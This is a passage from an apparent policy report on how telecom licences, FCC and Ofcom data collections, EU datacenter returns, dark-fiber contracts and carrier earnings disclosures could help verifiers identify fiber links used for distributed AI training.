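In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act to replace the Code. The act would let a company notify in one member state and operate across the EU. That would make carriers easier to find, but the notification would still be about the company. The Code still applies unless the European Parliament and the Council agree on a new law.

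### The United Kingdom and India

In the UK, a company can generally run a fiber network without an individual license, but many builders apply to the regulator, Ofcom, for code powers. These are rights under the UK's Electronic Communications Code, which is separate from the EU directive. They let a company install equipment in public roads without a separate street works license, avoid some planning applications, and ask a tribunal for access to private land when the owner refuses.

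When deciding whether to grant the powers, Ofcom considers how the network would benefit the public, whether the company could build it without them, whether it could share existing equipment, and whether it can pay for any damage. An applicant therefore has to describe the planned network and its purpose. Applicants often list only towns or regions, and Ofcom doesn't need strand counts or customer contracts for this assessment.

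The public-benefit test probably discourages applications for purely private links. An AI company that wants to connect two British sites could instead hire a carrier that already has code powers, and the carrier would need no new application for the route unless its powers are limited to certain places. Ofcom's register of companies with code powers therefore lists likely builders, but not all of them, because a company can also build with ordinary street permits and agreements with landowners.

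India registers the owners of passive infrastructure, which fills one of the gaps in the American system. Since 2000, an "Infrastructure Provider Category I" has been able to lease or sell dark fiber, ducts, rights of way and towers to licensed telecom operators. The public list of these providers includes companies that transmit no data themselves. But because their customers must be licensed operators, an AI company using the infrastructure would be at least one contract removed from the registered owner. India's Telecommunications Act of 2023 provides for a new system of authorizations, so a verifier has to check which rules applied when an owner registered.

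### Why the files are about companies

Section 214 dates from a time when telephone monopolies could charge their customers for unnecessary lines, so the regulator had a reason to examine each one. In a competitive market, the builder bears the loss if nobody wants the cable, so regulators no longer need to approve each route. They still care about who controls a carrier and whether it treats competitors and customers fairly. For those purposes, the company's name is enough, and some regulators collect network details later through regular data returns. Licensing in China, Russia and the Gulf reflects a different relationship between carrier and state.

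The table compares the filings on the six facts. A dash means that the filing doesn't have to contain the fact.

| Filing | Endpoints | Route | Number of fibers | Lit capacity | User | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US domestic blanket authority | No application | No application | No application | No application | No application | No application |
| US private network | No section 214 filing | No section 214 filing | No section 214 filing | No section 214 filing | No section 214 filing | No section 214 filing |
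| US international authority | – | – | – | – | – | Grant of authority |
| US submarine cable license | Landing stations | Between landing stations | Sometimes | Design capacity only | Owners, not customers | Grant of license |
| US transfer of control | – | Areas served | – | – | – | Sale of the company |
| Pennsylvania certificate | – | – | – | – | – | Grant of certificate |
| EU notification | – | Member states concerned | – | – | – | Estimated start of the company's activity |
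| UK code powers | – | Planned area | – | – | – | Grant of powers |
| India, passive infrastructure | – | – | – | – | – | Registration |

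## Data that regulators collect from carriers

License files mostly identify companies, so a regulator that wants to know where a network runs has to order carriers to report it. The FCC did this on an unusual scale in its special access data collection, which it ordered in December 2012. Carriers finished filing in February 2015, mostly with data for 2013. The collection is the best-documented American case of a regulator requiring carriers to disclose information about capacity between buildings, and it covered more of the six facts than any license filing does.

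### What the FCC asked for

"Special access" is an old trade name for a dedicated line between fixed points. The FCC's *Comprehensive Market Data Collection for Interstate Special Access Services* (2013), a justification written for the White House budget office, defines a dedicated service as one that carries data between designated points at 1.5 megabits per second or more in each direction, with guaranteed performance. The points can be two customer premises, so a wavelength service between two datacenters would normally qualify.

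The FCC wanted the data so it could regulate prices. It capped what the large local telephone companies could charge for these lines and relaxed the caps where they faced competition. In August 2012 it suspended its rules for deciding which areas were competitive, because the rules were a poor guide. It suspected that competition varied from one building to the next, which national totals would not have shown. A verifier also needs building-level data, to find links between particular sites.

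Carriers had to list the non-residential buildings they connected and the bandwidth they sold there. They also had to supply their monthly bills for each circuit, with the customer's name. The maps had to show which streets the fiber followed, but not its exact position in the street. Carriers gave the coordinates of each point where their network met another, to the nearest 0.0005 degrees (about 55 meters from north to south), and the year the point went live.

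The FCC's *Report and Order* (2013), which contains the filing instructions, required maps only from "competitive providers", those competing with the established local telephone companies. The FCC assumed that an established company had a line of some kind to every building in its territory. That was good enough for studying competition, but the maps omit the local fiber of companies such as AT&T and Verizon in their home territories.

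The collection was also limited to price-cap areas, where the established company's prices were capped. The FCC counted 13 such companies, averaging more than 6 million telephone lines each, and 754 mostly rural companies under a different system, with fewer than 8,000 each. The price-cap companies therefore had more than 90 percent of the lines. But telephone lines are concentrated where people live, while developers often build large datacenters where land and power are available. A long route between two such sites could leave the mapped area several times.

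### How links between datacenters would have appeared

Whether the data would have revealed a particular link depends on how the customer obtained the link. The FCC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Special Access Data Collection* (2014), written by agency staff, gives the answer for some arrangements.

A wavelength service is the easiest. The carrier reported both buildings, the bandwidth, the charges and the customer.

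Unlit dark fiber counted as a connection because someone could use it to provide a dedicated service. Its owner had to list the building where the fiber ended, but could enter zero for the bandwidth and did not have to report bills or revenue. Those entries would probably have stayed the same if a customer leased the fiber and attached its own equipment, so a zero could mean either unused fiber or a link carrying many terabits per second.

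Staff told owners to omit fiber they had leased out under an IRU, unless they kept other strands to the same building. The IRU holder was supposed to report it instead. This prevents double counting when both companies are carriers. When the holder is a cloud company using the fiber for itself, the link appears only if that company has to file as a provider.

The FCC staff were vague about whether a company serving its own facilities over a private fiber network had to respond. They wrote that such a company was not exempt, but added only that it "may still be required" to respond. The FCC claimed the legal power to collect data from common carriers and from other companies that provide interstate communications by wire or radio. A cloud company that bought lines probably did not have to answer the questions for purchasers, because the collection excluded end users that provide an information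 service from those questions.

The maps had to include middle-mile routes, which connect points inside a carrier's network, but the list of connected buildings did not. Within their franchise areas, cable companies had to map only the middle mile, so their maps could end well short of a datacenter. Other competitive providers had to map the last mile too. A carrier that sold a middle-mile path as a separate service also had to include it in the billing data.

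The table shows how these rules apply to a link that a competitive provider other than a cable company supplies in a price-cap area. A dash means the regulator did not request that fact in that collection.

| Form of link | Endpoints | Route | Number of fibers | Lit capacity | User | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength service | Both buildings | On the carrier's map | – | Bandwidth sold | Customer on the bill | Months billed in 2013 |
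| Dark fiber leased without an IRU | Each building, but not necessarily which two the customer had joined | On the carrier's map | – | Zero allowed | – | Present in 2013 |
| Dark fiber leased under an IRU | Only if the holder had to file | Only if the holder had to file | – | Only if the holder had to file | – | Only if the holder had to file |
| Private network | Unclear whether the owner had to file | Unclear | – | Unclear | – | Unclear |

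The collection best captured links of a few hundred gigabits per second, which customers tend to buy as wavelengths. Synchronous training needs larger links, which usually run on leased dark fiber or a company's own cable, where the rules were weakest.

### The cost, and what carriers said they could not supply

The FCC at first expected about 6,400 respondents, or about 6,500 according to the 2013 order. During the budget office's review, the FCC dropped purchasers that had spent less than $5 million on dedicated services in 2013. That left about 4,000 respondents, of which the FCC counted roughly 1,750 as providers and 2,250 as purchasers. It estimated that they would need 536,000 hours of staff time, or 134 hours each, costing about $33.5 million in total. Software and outside help would cost another $6 million to $10 million.

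Individual carriers' estimates varied enormously around the average. BT Americas, a business carrier, expected to need 100 to 120 hours, while CenturyLink expected to need 40,000. Comcast claimed it would need more than 500,000 hours and $50 million, almost all of it for maps. That was nearly as many hours as the FCC expected for the whole industry. The FCC called Comcast's estimate "strikingly excessive" and used 22,500 hours in its calculation instead. Comcast's estimate included 15,000 hours of site visits that the FCC had since made unnecessary.

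Carriers that dislike a request have an obvious reason to inflate its cost. BT Americas and its allies said that CenturyLink's estimate "hardly seems credible", though they wanted the collection to go ahead and had their own reason to play the cost down. Complaints about records that did not exist are easier to believe, because they are specific and several companies made similar ones:

- Alaska Communications Systems did not record whether a connection was fiber or copper.
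- Small cable companies had customers' addresses but almost never their coordinates.
- The cable associations said their members had no maps of the fiber running to individual customers.
- Members of a rural carriers' association generally had middle-mile maps but no last-mile maps, according to the FCC.
- Cincinnati Bell said that billing systems did not track bandwidth in the categories the FCC wanted.

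A verifier therefore shouldn't assume that every carrier can produce a complete map on request. These complaints are from 2013, and a company building a new long-distance route for a hyperscaler probably keeps much better records than a small cable operator did then. But a link can include older fiber that the carrier acquired with another company, and the records for that fiber may be poor.

The FCC relaxed its requirements for details that it could reconstruct. It accepted street addresses in place of coordinates and let carriers enter "unknown" for building type. It refused a proposal from the cable associations to let companies submit whatever maps they had, because its staff would have had to combine thousands of incompatible files into one map. It also rejected automated uploads of billing records, which it said would be unintelligible. Much of the effort in the collection went into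 making different companies' records comparable, and an international verifier would face the same problem across several countries.

AT&T supported collecting the maps of competitors' fiber, which could help show that it faced competition, but opposed collecting the price data, which could show that it was overcharging. Sprint, which bought these lines from the established companies, supported the collection as a way to investigate their market power. The FCC had allies in the industry because some large companies expected the data to help them. It's hard to see which carrier would have a similar reason to support a register of AI links.

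### Penalties

The FCC could fine a company that failed to file up to $160,000 per violation or per day, with a maximum of $1,575,000 for a continuing violation. Comcast's estimate of the cost of compliance was more than thirty times that maximum. A company that believed such an estimate would have saved money by paying the fine, unless the FCC found several separate violations. False statements could lead to fines or imprisonment under criminal law.

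These amounts would be trivial for an AI developer. The maximum fine is less than half a percent of the $410 million cost of the fiber in Epoch AI's hypothetical design.

The FCC had two ways to detect missing or false returns. Companies that reported ordinary broadband connections on another form had to certify whether the special access collection applied to them, which gave the agency a list of companies to check. It also asked both sellers and buyers about some of the same purchases to compare their answers. This second check weakened when the budget office's review made many of the buyers' questions voluntary. Neither check would reliably find a private network whose owner sells nothing and files no other returns.

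### Who could see the answers

The FCC let outsiders examine the data so that they could argue about the price rules, but only outside lawyers and consultants who took no part in their clients' competitive decisions could see the most sensitive material. They had to use a secure system run by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, and could not save, email or print anything from it.

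Fifty people applied for access, and eight parties objected, including a consultancy acting for 126 clients. The FCC's *Order and Modified Data Collection Protective Order* (2015) rejected most of the objections as both too late and wrong on the merits. One cable company had warned that maps of its fiber routes could expose it to sabotage. The FCC took that risk seriously, as did other government agencies, which had raised concerns about critical infrastructure during the budget office's review.

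The FCC therefore removed detail from the data before outsiders could see them. Reviewers could learn which carriers had fiber in a census block, or how far a building was from fiber, but not the fiber's route. The FCC replaced customers' names with codes. If a line's bandwidth was above one gigabit per second, the FCC showed only that it exceeded that speed.

The FCC argued that exact speeds above one gigabit hardly matter for studying competition, since the main cost is laying the fiber. They matter a great deal to a verifier, who without them could not have told a 2-gigabit line from a 400-gigabit wavelength, which is 200 times as fast. An outside reviewer could not have identified an inter-site link once routes, names and speeds were removed. The full returns were much more useful, but only the government had them.

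### What the FCC did with the data

In April 2017 the FCC used the collection to decide where to remove price caps from the last stretch to the customer. A county counted as competitive if at least half of the locations with demand for these services were within half a mile of a location served by a competitor. It also counted if a cable company offered broadband in at least three quarters of the county's census blocks. A federal appeals court upheld most of the decision in 2018 but sent back the part about lines between carriers' own facilities. The FCC decided that part again in 2019, still relying on the 2013 data.

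The agency had said from the start that it would collect the data only once, and it did not repeat the collection for later reviews of the counties. The 2017 rules base those reviews on cable companies' regular broadband filings, which are cheaper to collect but do not list circuits, customers or fiber routes. The 2013 data are now mostly of historical interest for AI sites, though they could still help a government agency with access to them establish where older fiber runs.

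The FCC needed 26 months from the order to the last filing deadline, and another seven to settle the objections to outside access. In that time, an AI developer could lease dark fiber, light it and finish a 100-day training run several times over. To be useful for verification, a collection would have to run continuously, in a format agreed in advance.

### The FCC's regular returns

The FCC's regular *Fiber Deployment Update*, which ended with figures for 1998, gave route miles and fiber miles for individual companies, including long-distance carriers. Large local telephone companies also filed infrastructure reports through the Automated Reporting Management Information System (ARMIS) that gave the length of their fiber in each area they served. In 2008 the FCC released them from that duty, subject to conditions.

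Reviving either series would not help a verifier much. Company totals can show that a carrier is building quickly, but not which buildings it has connected. They would be more useful as a check on other records. If a carrier reported 2,000 new route miles in a state and the verifier had permits for only 1,200, the verifier would still have to account for the other 800.

The Broadband Data Collection is now the largest network filing that the FCC collects. Twice a year, internet providers report the locations where they offer mass-market broadband, with the technology and the maximum advertised speed. The FCC publishes the results on a national map that shows individual locations. A dedicated link between datacenters isn't a mass-market service, so carriers don't report it there, but the map can show that a carrier has fiber near a site.

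Carriers also report their revenue every year on Form 499-A, which is used to calculate their contributions to a fund that subsidizes telephone and broadband service. The form divides revenue by type of service, including private lines, but not by route or customer. A company that sells no telecommunications to others generally has nothing to report. The public can look up which companies file, which supplements the license records because some filers never had to apply for a license.

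Outage reports are more promising because each concerns a particular failure at a particular time. A carrier has to report an outage of at least 30 minutes if it exceeds certain thresholds. One of these is 667 "OC3 minutes". An OC3 is an older unit of capacity equal to about 155 megabits per second, so a 30-minute outage reaches the threshold if about 3.5 gigabits per second are lost. Losing a single 400-gigabit wavelength for half an hour exceeds the threshold more than a hundredfold.

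A report on such a failure could reveal a cable's location and approximate capacity. But a link that never fails produces no report, and backup routes prevent many failures from becoming outages. The reporting duty also applies only to companies that provide communications to others for a fee, which leaves out private networks. If a digger cuts a carrier's dark fiber, the carrier may not know how much capacity the customer had lit. The FCC presumes that the reports are confidential, though it shares them with some federal and state agencies for public safety.

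The international circuit report comes closest to measuring capacity directly. Each year, licensees of submarine cables between the US and other countries report how much the cables can carry, and companies report how much of that capacity they hold. Since 2017 the report has left out land and satellite circuits, so it would not include a fiber link from a datacenter in New York State to one in Quebec. The report could show that a company holds 20 terabits per second on a submarine cable, but not which datacenters use that capacity.

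| Return | Unit | Coverage | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special access collection | Building, circuit and fiber route | Price-cap areas, mostly for 2013 | The FCC; approved outside reviewers in blurred form |
| *Fiber Deployment Update* | Route miles and fiber miles per company | Major carriers, until 1998 | The public |
| ARMIS infrastructure reports | Length of fiber per company and area | Large local telephone companies, until the FCC released them in 2008 | The public |
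| Broadband Data Collection | Location and advertised speed | Mass-market internet service | The public, for availability |
| Form 499-A | Dollars per type of service | Companies that sell telecommunications | The FCC and the fund's administrator; the list of filers is public |
| Outage reports | Single outage | Communications sold to others, above a threshold | The FCC and some other agencies |
| International circuit report | Bits per second per cable | Submarine cables only | The FCC; the public sees mainly totals |

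The most widely published filings cover household services or give company-wide totals. Filings that describe individual circuits or failures are mostly confidential. A verifier working inside the US government could combine these filings, for instance by searching outage reports for cables near known AI sites. Separate US rules on customer information limit what carriers may reveal about an individual customer's service.

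### Information powers in Britain and the EU

Section 135 of the Communications Act 2003 lets Ofcom demand the information it needs for its regulatory work, so it doesn't need a special program like the FCC's each time it wants network data. The power covers network operators and anyone else who appears to have the relevant information, so in principle Ofcom could send a demand to a cloud company about its private fiber. Ofcom has to describe what it wants, explain why and keep the demand proportionate. It can fine a company up to £2 million for failing to answer.

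In the Telecoms Access Review, Ofcom sets the terms on which BT's network division, Openreach, must sell access to its competitors for the five years from April 2026. To decide where Openreach faces enough competition, Ofcom needs to know where other companies' networks run and which business premises and telephone exchanges they can reach. It uses its statutory power to demand this information from the operators. The market for connections between exchanges is especially relevant here, because a long-distance link between datacenters may use the same routes.

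Like the FCC, Ofcom publishes its conclusions and removes confidential figures. The Communications Act generally bars Ofcom from disclosing information about a particular business without that business's consent, except for listed purposes. Ofcom can request only the information it needs for its own functions. In an investigation of leased lines, it can ask about routes and capacity, but probably not whether the customer is training an AI model.

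Article 20 of the European Electronic Communications Code gives regulators in EU member states a similar power. They can require network data "disaggregated at local level" and ask about planned developments that could affect competitors. If the operators' answers aren't enough, they can turn to other companies in telecommunications or closely related sectors, which might include a datacenter owner. Article 22 requires regular surveys of where broadband networks reach, but these surveys, like the American broadband map, cover service to homes and businesses.

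British and EU regulators could therefore ask a carrier a precise question about two named datacenters if it served one of their existing tasks, but they have had little reason to. Their published data can't show that a particular link doesn't exist, because the regulators may never have asked about it.

### The EU's datacenter returns

The EU also collects network figures from the datacenters themselves. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, operators report once a year on every datacenter whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. The one-gigawatt cap considered earlier is 2,000 times that threshold, so any AI site of interest would be far above the threshold. Datacenters used exclusively for defense or civil protection are exempt.

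Most of the required figures concern energy, water and waste heat, but the operator must also report the bandwidth for incoming and outgoing traffic and the amount of data received and sent during the year. Because the duty falls on the operator, it applies whether the site's fiber comes from a carrier or belongs to a private network, an advantage that none of the American returns has.

Both figures are totals for the site. A datacenter with 136 terabits per second of outgoing bandwidth might have one link like WhiteFiber's or many connections to different places, and the return doesn't include where any of them lead. A large dedicated link should raise the totals at both ends, so a verifier could compare the returns of two sites suspected of sharing one. However, other sites might have similar totals by coincidence.

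The annual traffic may be more revealing than the bandwidth. One exabyte (a billion gigabytes) a year averages about 254 gigabits per second. A site that sent out a trillion 16-bit parameters every minute, all year, would report slightly more than one exabyte. In Epoch AI's design for a 72-trillion-parameter model, each site would send about 260 exabytes in each direction around the ring during the 100-day run. If the low-communication version worked at 1.2 terabits per second, it would send at most about 1.3 exabytes over the run. An ordinary cloud datacenter might send as much, so the annual total is a much better sign of synchronous training than of low-communication training.

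These comparisons work only if the operator includes dedicated links as well as internet connections and counts them the same way each year. A verifier should also expect gaps. Many operators did not report in the first round, due in September 2024, partly because some member states had not yet put the directive into national law. Operators that rent out space may not know how much traffic tenants send over equipment the tenants own.

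The directive requires operators to publish basic information about each site, including its annual traffic, but exempts trade secrets and confidential information. The returns go into a European database, and the Commission publishes only totals and averages for each member state and for the EU. A national total can't reveal one site's bandwidth unless the country has very few large datacenters. The individual returns would be valuable to a verifier, but for now only the authorities that run the scheme can see them.

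## Wholesale contracts and company accounts

A wholesale contract covers particular fibers between particular places, so it is much better evidence about a single link than a regulator's returns, which usually combine many links into one total. The signing companies normally keep these contracts private, but a few are public because American securities law required the seller to publish them. One of the most detailed dates from 1996, when Qwest, a Denver company building a national fiber network, sold an IRU to the telephone company Frontier. Qwest's *Amendment No. 4 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1997), filed before its public share offering, includes the agreement without its prices.

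The contract is thirty years old, but dark-fiber sellers and buyers still have to agree on much the same terms, often before the seller has finished planning the route.

### A dark-fiber contract, clause by clause

The agreement divides Qwest's network into segments, each running between two cities. Attached schedules contain the route maps, delivery dates and endpoint cities. Qwest didn't yet have permission to dig everywhere when it signed, so it could still change the cable's route as long as the cable passed through the listed cities. Where the contract included a detailed city map, Qwest needed Frontier's approval to move the cable more than 1,200 feet. Qwest could also build part of one segment in Mexico if the two companies found no affordable way to keep it in the United States. If it had, a verifier relying on American permits would have found a gap in the route.

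The final route appears in the "as-built" drawings of the finished cable. Qwest had to give Frontier these drawings, along with technical specifications of the cable and its splices, within 90 days after Frontier accepted a segment. If Qwest later had to move the cable, new drawings were due within 60 days. A verifier should therefore ask for the latest as-built drawings as well as the contract.

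The endpoints in the contract are cities, which is too vague for a verifier. Frontier's own network would join the fibers at "Connecting Points", whose exact locations the companies would agree on later. Frontier could ask for more connecting points along the route with 90 days' notice. Qwest made each connection and billed Frontier for the work, so those invoices would be better evidence of endpoints than the contract. Even a precise connecting point may lie outside the customer's building. In one agreement held by Law Insider, an online library of contracts, the carrier's responsibility ends at the splice or patch point where the customer's own cable begins, and that cable could continue for miles.

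Frontier bought 24 strands, with an option to double the number across the whole network within 186 days. A separate 30-day option covered only the stretch between Sacramento and Seattle. On a few segments, Qwest would deliver the strands in two batches of twelve. Frontier could therefore have held 12, 24 or 48 strands under the same contract, depending on the place and date.

Contracts also differ in their units. In another agreement in Law Insider, the carrier Cogent initially took a single strand on each segment, so a verifier shouldn't assume that "one fiber" means a pair. A third contract there calculates fiber miles from the customer's strands alone, whereas a carrier announcing a new cable would normally count every strand in it.

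The Qwest contract doesn't set the lit capacity. Frontier could use any electronics that didn't endanger or interfere with the rest of the system, and Qwest supplied none. In 1996 the best commercial equipment sent about 16 channels of 2.5 gigabits per second down a pair, so Frontier's twelve pairs could have carried roughly 480 gigabits per second. At the 51.2 terabits per second per pair that Epoch AI assumes, they would carry 614 terabits per second, nearly 1,300 times as much, if such old fiber could support it. The contract does name the makes of fiber that Qwest could install, which would help an engineer estimate how much the pairs could carry.

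Frontier's electricity bills would not solve this problem. Its equipment shared buildings with Qwest's about every 60 miles, and Frontier paid for power according to its share of the floor space. Its bills would have stayed much the same if it had installed more powerful equipment in the same space.

Acceptance tests help establish when fiber was working. Qwest had to test the fibers span by span, with five days' notice so that Frontier could watch, and hand over the results. Once a whole segment passed, Frontier had 30 days to accept or reject it, and silence counted as acceptance. Such tests typically measure how much light the glass and its splices lose. They usually take place before the buyer has installed anything, so the first traffic may come months later.

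Frontier's rights to a segment began after it had accepted the segment and paid in full, and lasted until Frontier judged that the fibers were no longer economically useful. Qwest redacted the length of the minimum period, but a similar contract in Law Insider sets it at twenty years from acceptance. Toward the end of that period, Qwest could ask Frontier to give up any segment left unused for 30 days in a row. Qwest then had a reason to check whether the fibers were in use, but it didn't need to know how much traffic they carried.

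After acceptance, a maintenance schedule applied. Maintenance usually produces a long series of records, because a carrier has to warn every customer on the cable before it opens a splice for planned work. The Qwest agreement has an article on assignments and transfers of dark fiber, and it let Frontier show the terms to certain companies that might acquire some of the strands. An AI developer could therefore be the second or third holder of an IRU and not appear in the original contract. A current list of customers to notify about maintenance may identify the customer better than that contract does.

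Under the cost-sharing clauses, Qwest divided part of the cost of relocating a cable according to each holder's share of the strands. It could divide some property taxes the same way. A carrier with several customers on one cable therefore needs an up-to-date record of how many strands each customer holds, information that public announcements rarely include.

Finally, the whole agreement was confidential, though either company could show it to its lenders and advisers. Either could also disclose it when the law required, but had to inform the other promptly. A government could therefore require a carrier to hand over such a contract without making the carrier breach the agreement, but the customer would soon learn of the inquiry.

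### Newer terms, and orders for wavelengths

Some carriers publish their standard dark-fiber terms but keep individual orders private. FiberLight's *Attachment D Dark Fiber Lease and Colocation Product Rider* (2023) leaves the specific route to the carrier's "absolute discretion". Only the order specifies the equipment where the customer's fibers end. FiberLight can also lease part of the system from another owner or obtain it under an IRU, so a customer may be using fiber owned by a company it has never dealt with.

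Verizon's *Dark Fiber* (2022) allows Verizon to relocate the cable if the move doesn't materially change the route or the fiber's performance. If the work affects the customer's equipment, the customer must disconnect and reconnect it at its own expense. Both sets of terms help show which documents to request, but neither identifies a link.

An order for a wavelength service is simpler because the carrier runs the equipment. It states the speed, the two endpoints, the price and the term. An endpoint's address may include a floor or room, since a technician has to know where to plug in the cable. The order usually doesn't specify the path or the fiber strands, and the carrier may move the channel to other fibers unless the customer has paid for a particular route.

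A verifier can read the lit capacity directly from such orders, but needs all of them to find the total. A customer who wanted to match WhiteFiber's link could split the hundreds of channels among several carriers. An order's endpoint may also be an exchange where the customer connects to a second carrier. The table compares the two kinds of contract.

| Fact | Qwest–Frontier IRU | Typical wavelength order |
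|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | Cities in the contract; exact connecting points agreed later | Two addresses, though one may be an exchange |
| Route | Provisional maps, then as-built drawings | Usually absent |
| Number of fibers | 24, with options for up to 48 | Absent |
| Lit capacity | Absent | Speed of each channel |
| User | Frontier, unless it passed the fibers on | The company that pays, which may resell the channel |
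| Date | Acceptance of each segment | Start of service or billing |

### Which contracts become public

A company listed in the United States generally has to publish a contract as an exhibit to its filings only if the contract is material and falls outside its ordinary business, or if its business substantially depends on it. Qwest was a young company financing its network with a few big sales, so it filed its contracts with Frontier, WorldCom and GTE. The WorldCom agreement is reproduced in FindLaw's *IRU Agreement* and the GTE agreement in FindLaw's *IRU Agreement* (1997). Each buyer took 24 strands, so where all three used the same cable, an outsider could tell who held 72 of its strands.

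Verizon, by contrast, had revenue of $34.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Varghese, in *Verizon lifts annual forecasts, signs more than $2 billion AI infrastructure deal*. A customer that paid $1 billion for fiber in a single quarter would account for about 3 percent of that. A contract of that size can support a very large training run and still be too small for Verizon to have to file it.

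Published contracts also omit details. Qwest left in the buyer's name and the number of strands, but removed the prices and the number of equipment sites along the route. The seller removed the new cable's fiber count from Law Insider's *Cost Sharing and IRU Agreement* (1999), a contract between another network builder and Cable & Wireless USA. Qwest had to apply to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for confidential treatment, but since 2019 companies have generally been able to make such redactions without applying first. They can also leave out attached schedules that investors don't need, and a dark-fiber contract's maps and endpoints are usually in the schedules.

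The buyer's accounts are even less likely to help. A cloud company may include fiber in the leases or purchase commitments in its annual report, but it has little reason to list one route separately from its spending on buildings and equipment. State-owned carriers may leave other records, such as tender notices.

### What Lumen tells investors

Lumen, a listed American carrier with a network of roughly 350,000 route miles, calls the custom networks it builds for large customers Private Connectivity Fabric. Lumen (2026) reported in November that it had signed another $700 million of these deals since January, for a total of more than $13.5 billion. *Earnings call transcript* (2025) gives a total of just under $9 billion in mid-2025, so Lumen must have signed about $3.8 billion of contracts in the second half of that year. Investors can follow the program from quarter to quarter, but they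 can't assign any of the money to a route.

On the 2025 call, Lumen's management also said it expected about two more years of construction, after which the contracts would bring in more than $400 million a year for the rest of their 20-year terms. Twenty years at that rate comes to $8 billion, roughly the total Lumen had then signed. The revenue probably won't depend on how much traffic the customers send, because a dark-fiber customer normally pays the same whether it lights all its strands or none.

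The dollar figures are also a poor guide to the amount of fiber. Lumen told investors that pulling new cable through conduit it already owns is more profitable and less risky than building a new route, which is "inherently expensive". A customer could pay far more for a few strands along a new route than for many strands in an existing conduit. The announced total combines both kinds of work.

Lumen's figure for AI traffic has limited relevance here because it covers the company's public internet backbone and wouldn't include traffic on a customer's private fiber. Narcisi (2026), in *Lumen CEO*, reports that AI traffic on the backbone had grown by more than 1,000 percent since April, though it was still a small share of the total. Lumen's chief executive took this as a sign that businesses were starting to use AI models in earnest. For wavelength services, the November release gave only a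 growth rate, a 22 percent rise in sales from the previous quarter.

Lumen's records may also include the 1996 contract for those 24 strands. Lumen, then called CenturyLink, bought the seller, Qwest, in 2011. In 2017 it bought Level 3, which by then owned the former long-distance business of the buyer, Frontier.

### Verizon's contracts with Google and Amazon

Verizon's chief executive, Dan Schulman, said the July 2026 dark-fiber contract with Google was worth "well in excess of a billion dollars", according to Fierce Network's *Verizon touts $1B deal with Google to connect AI data centers* (2026). Converge Digest reports that the contract covers several routes and that Verizon expects revenue from its AI program to begin in 2027. The number of strands and the places they connect are not public.

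Financial analysts had trouble interpreting the deal too. David Barden of New Street Research wondered whether Verizon was selling construction, existing capacity or something else. Peter Supino of Wolfe Research objected that Verizon's figures for the whole program were lifetime values of contracts whose length it hadn't disclosed. A billion dollars is $200 million a year over five years, or $50 million a year over twenty. At the average cost per mile in Epoch AI's hypothetical network, a billion dollars would pay for about 7,300 miles of new cable with 144 fiber pairs. It could instead pay for a few strands on a larger number of existing routes.

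In October Verizon announced a deal with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, worth more than $2 billion. Varghese describes it as high-capacity fiber connections for AWS datacenters, while The Daily Upside's *Verizon’s Comeback Tries to Cut Through SpaceX Static* specifies dark fiber. In its results, Verizon (2026) calls the deal a "commercial framework" for scaling distributed computing. Companies often use a framework agreement to set prices and terms for later orders. If this deal works that way, Verizon and AWS may not yet have chosen all the routes, and a verifier would need the orders as well as the main contract.

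Earnings calls can at least suggest which carriers to ask, though the list may be long. *AT&T Said It Added Record 769,000 Internet Connections in Third Quarter* (Keith, 2026) reports that AT&T's chief executive named AWS and Microsoft among the companies it was working with. He also said that more than 80 percent of mapped American datacenters were within a mile of AT&T's fiber, so finding AT&T fiber near two AI sites is little evidence that AT&T connects them.

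### Zayo's 8,000 miles

Zayo has been privately owned since 2020. Its annual reports from its time as a listed company are still public, but they predate the AI construction boom. Lenders and bondholders of private carriers often receive financial reports, and sometimes details of large contracts, but they must keep them confidential. Outsiders therefore have to rely mainly on press releases. Zayo's releases give no contract values, but they reveal more about cables than Lumen's totals do. However, press releases do not have to be audited, and Zayo can stop publishing these details at any time.

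In April 2026 Zayo announced an 8,000-mile construction program, identified the main customer only as a "leading global AI infrastructure partner" and said it would give details later. In August it named Nvidia, the AI chip maker, in connection with a build of more than 8,000 miles. The two releases probably describe the same project, because both include six new long-distance routes and put Zayo's total construction at more than 15,000 route miles. A separate August project should have raised that total to about 23,000. But the April release lists nine corridors for additional fiber while the August one counts ten markets, and Zayo hasn't said that Nvidia was the unnamed April customer. Nvidia could be a second customer on the same routes.

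The announced 15 million fiber miles average 1,875 strands per route mile, or about 937 pairs. At Epoch AI's 51.2 terabits per second per pair, a rough estimate of the potential capacity is 48 petabits per second, eight times the capacity between neighboring sites in Epoch's ten-gigawatt design. The announcements don't show that Nvidia can now connect datacenters at that rate.

An average can be far from the strand count on any one route. If Zayo put 864 strands, a common cable size, on each of the 3,000 miles of new routes, it would have to add about 2,480 strands on each of the 5,000 miles of existing routes to reach the total. If it instead added 864 strands on the existing routes, the new routes would need 3,560. The average also varies across Zayo's construction. Zayo gives about 20 million fiber miles for all 15,000 route miles under construction, which leaves only about 700 strands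 per route mile outside the 8,000-mile build.

The 48-petabit figure also assumes that every fiber pair has transmission equipment. The same fiber could carry 114 petabits per second with the 152-wavelength system described earlier, or 19 at 20 terabits per pair. All of these figures are potential capacity. Current lit capacity may be zero on some routes, because Zayo was still building them.

Nvidia's share is unknown. Zayo wrote in April that it would keep "significant available capacity" for other customers, and its spokesperson told Casper in August that significant capacity beyond Nvidia's needs would be available to them. If Nvidia can use one percent of the strands, or about nine pairs per route, its potential capacity is roughly 460 terabits per second, still more than three times what WhiteFiber's link carries. If it can use half, its potential capacity is 24 petabits per second.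 Nvidia may also have bought wavelengths, in which case its orders would show its capacity and the strand count would be irrelevant.

Zayo also leaves out the datacenters at the ends of each route, listing only pairs of cities, such as Denver and Chicago or Atlanta and Ashburn, Virginia. Each metropolitan area may contain many datacenters, and a rural site may connect partway along a route. It's also unclear whether Nvidia would be the user. According to the August release, the network will also serve smaller cloud companies and AI developers, and Nvidia could reserve capacity for companies that run its chips.

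To use the announcement as evidence about one link, a verifier would need the customer's schedule of strands and endpoints, the as-built drawings, and an inventory of the equipment at both ends. Zayo should have the schedule and the drawings, but it would have the inventory only if it operates the equipment.

### Capacity swaps and misleading revenue

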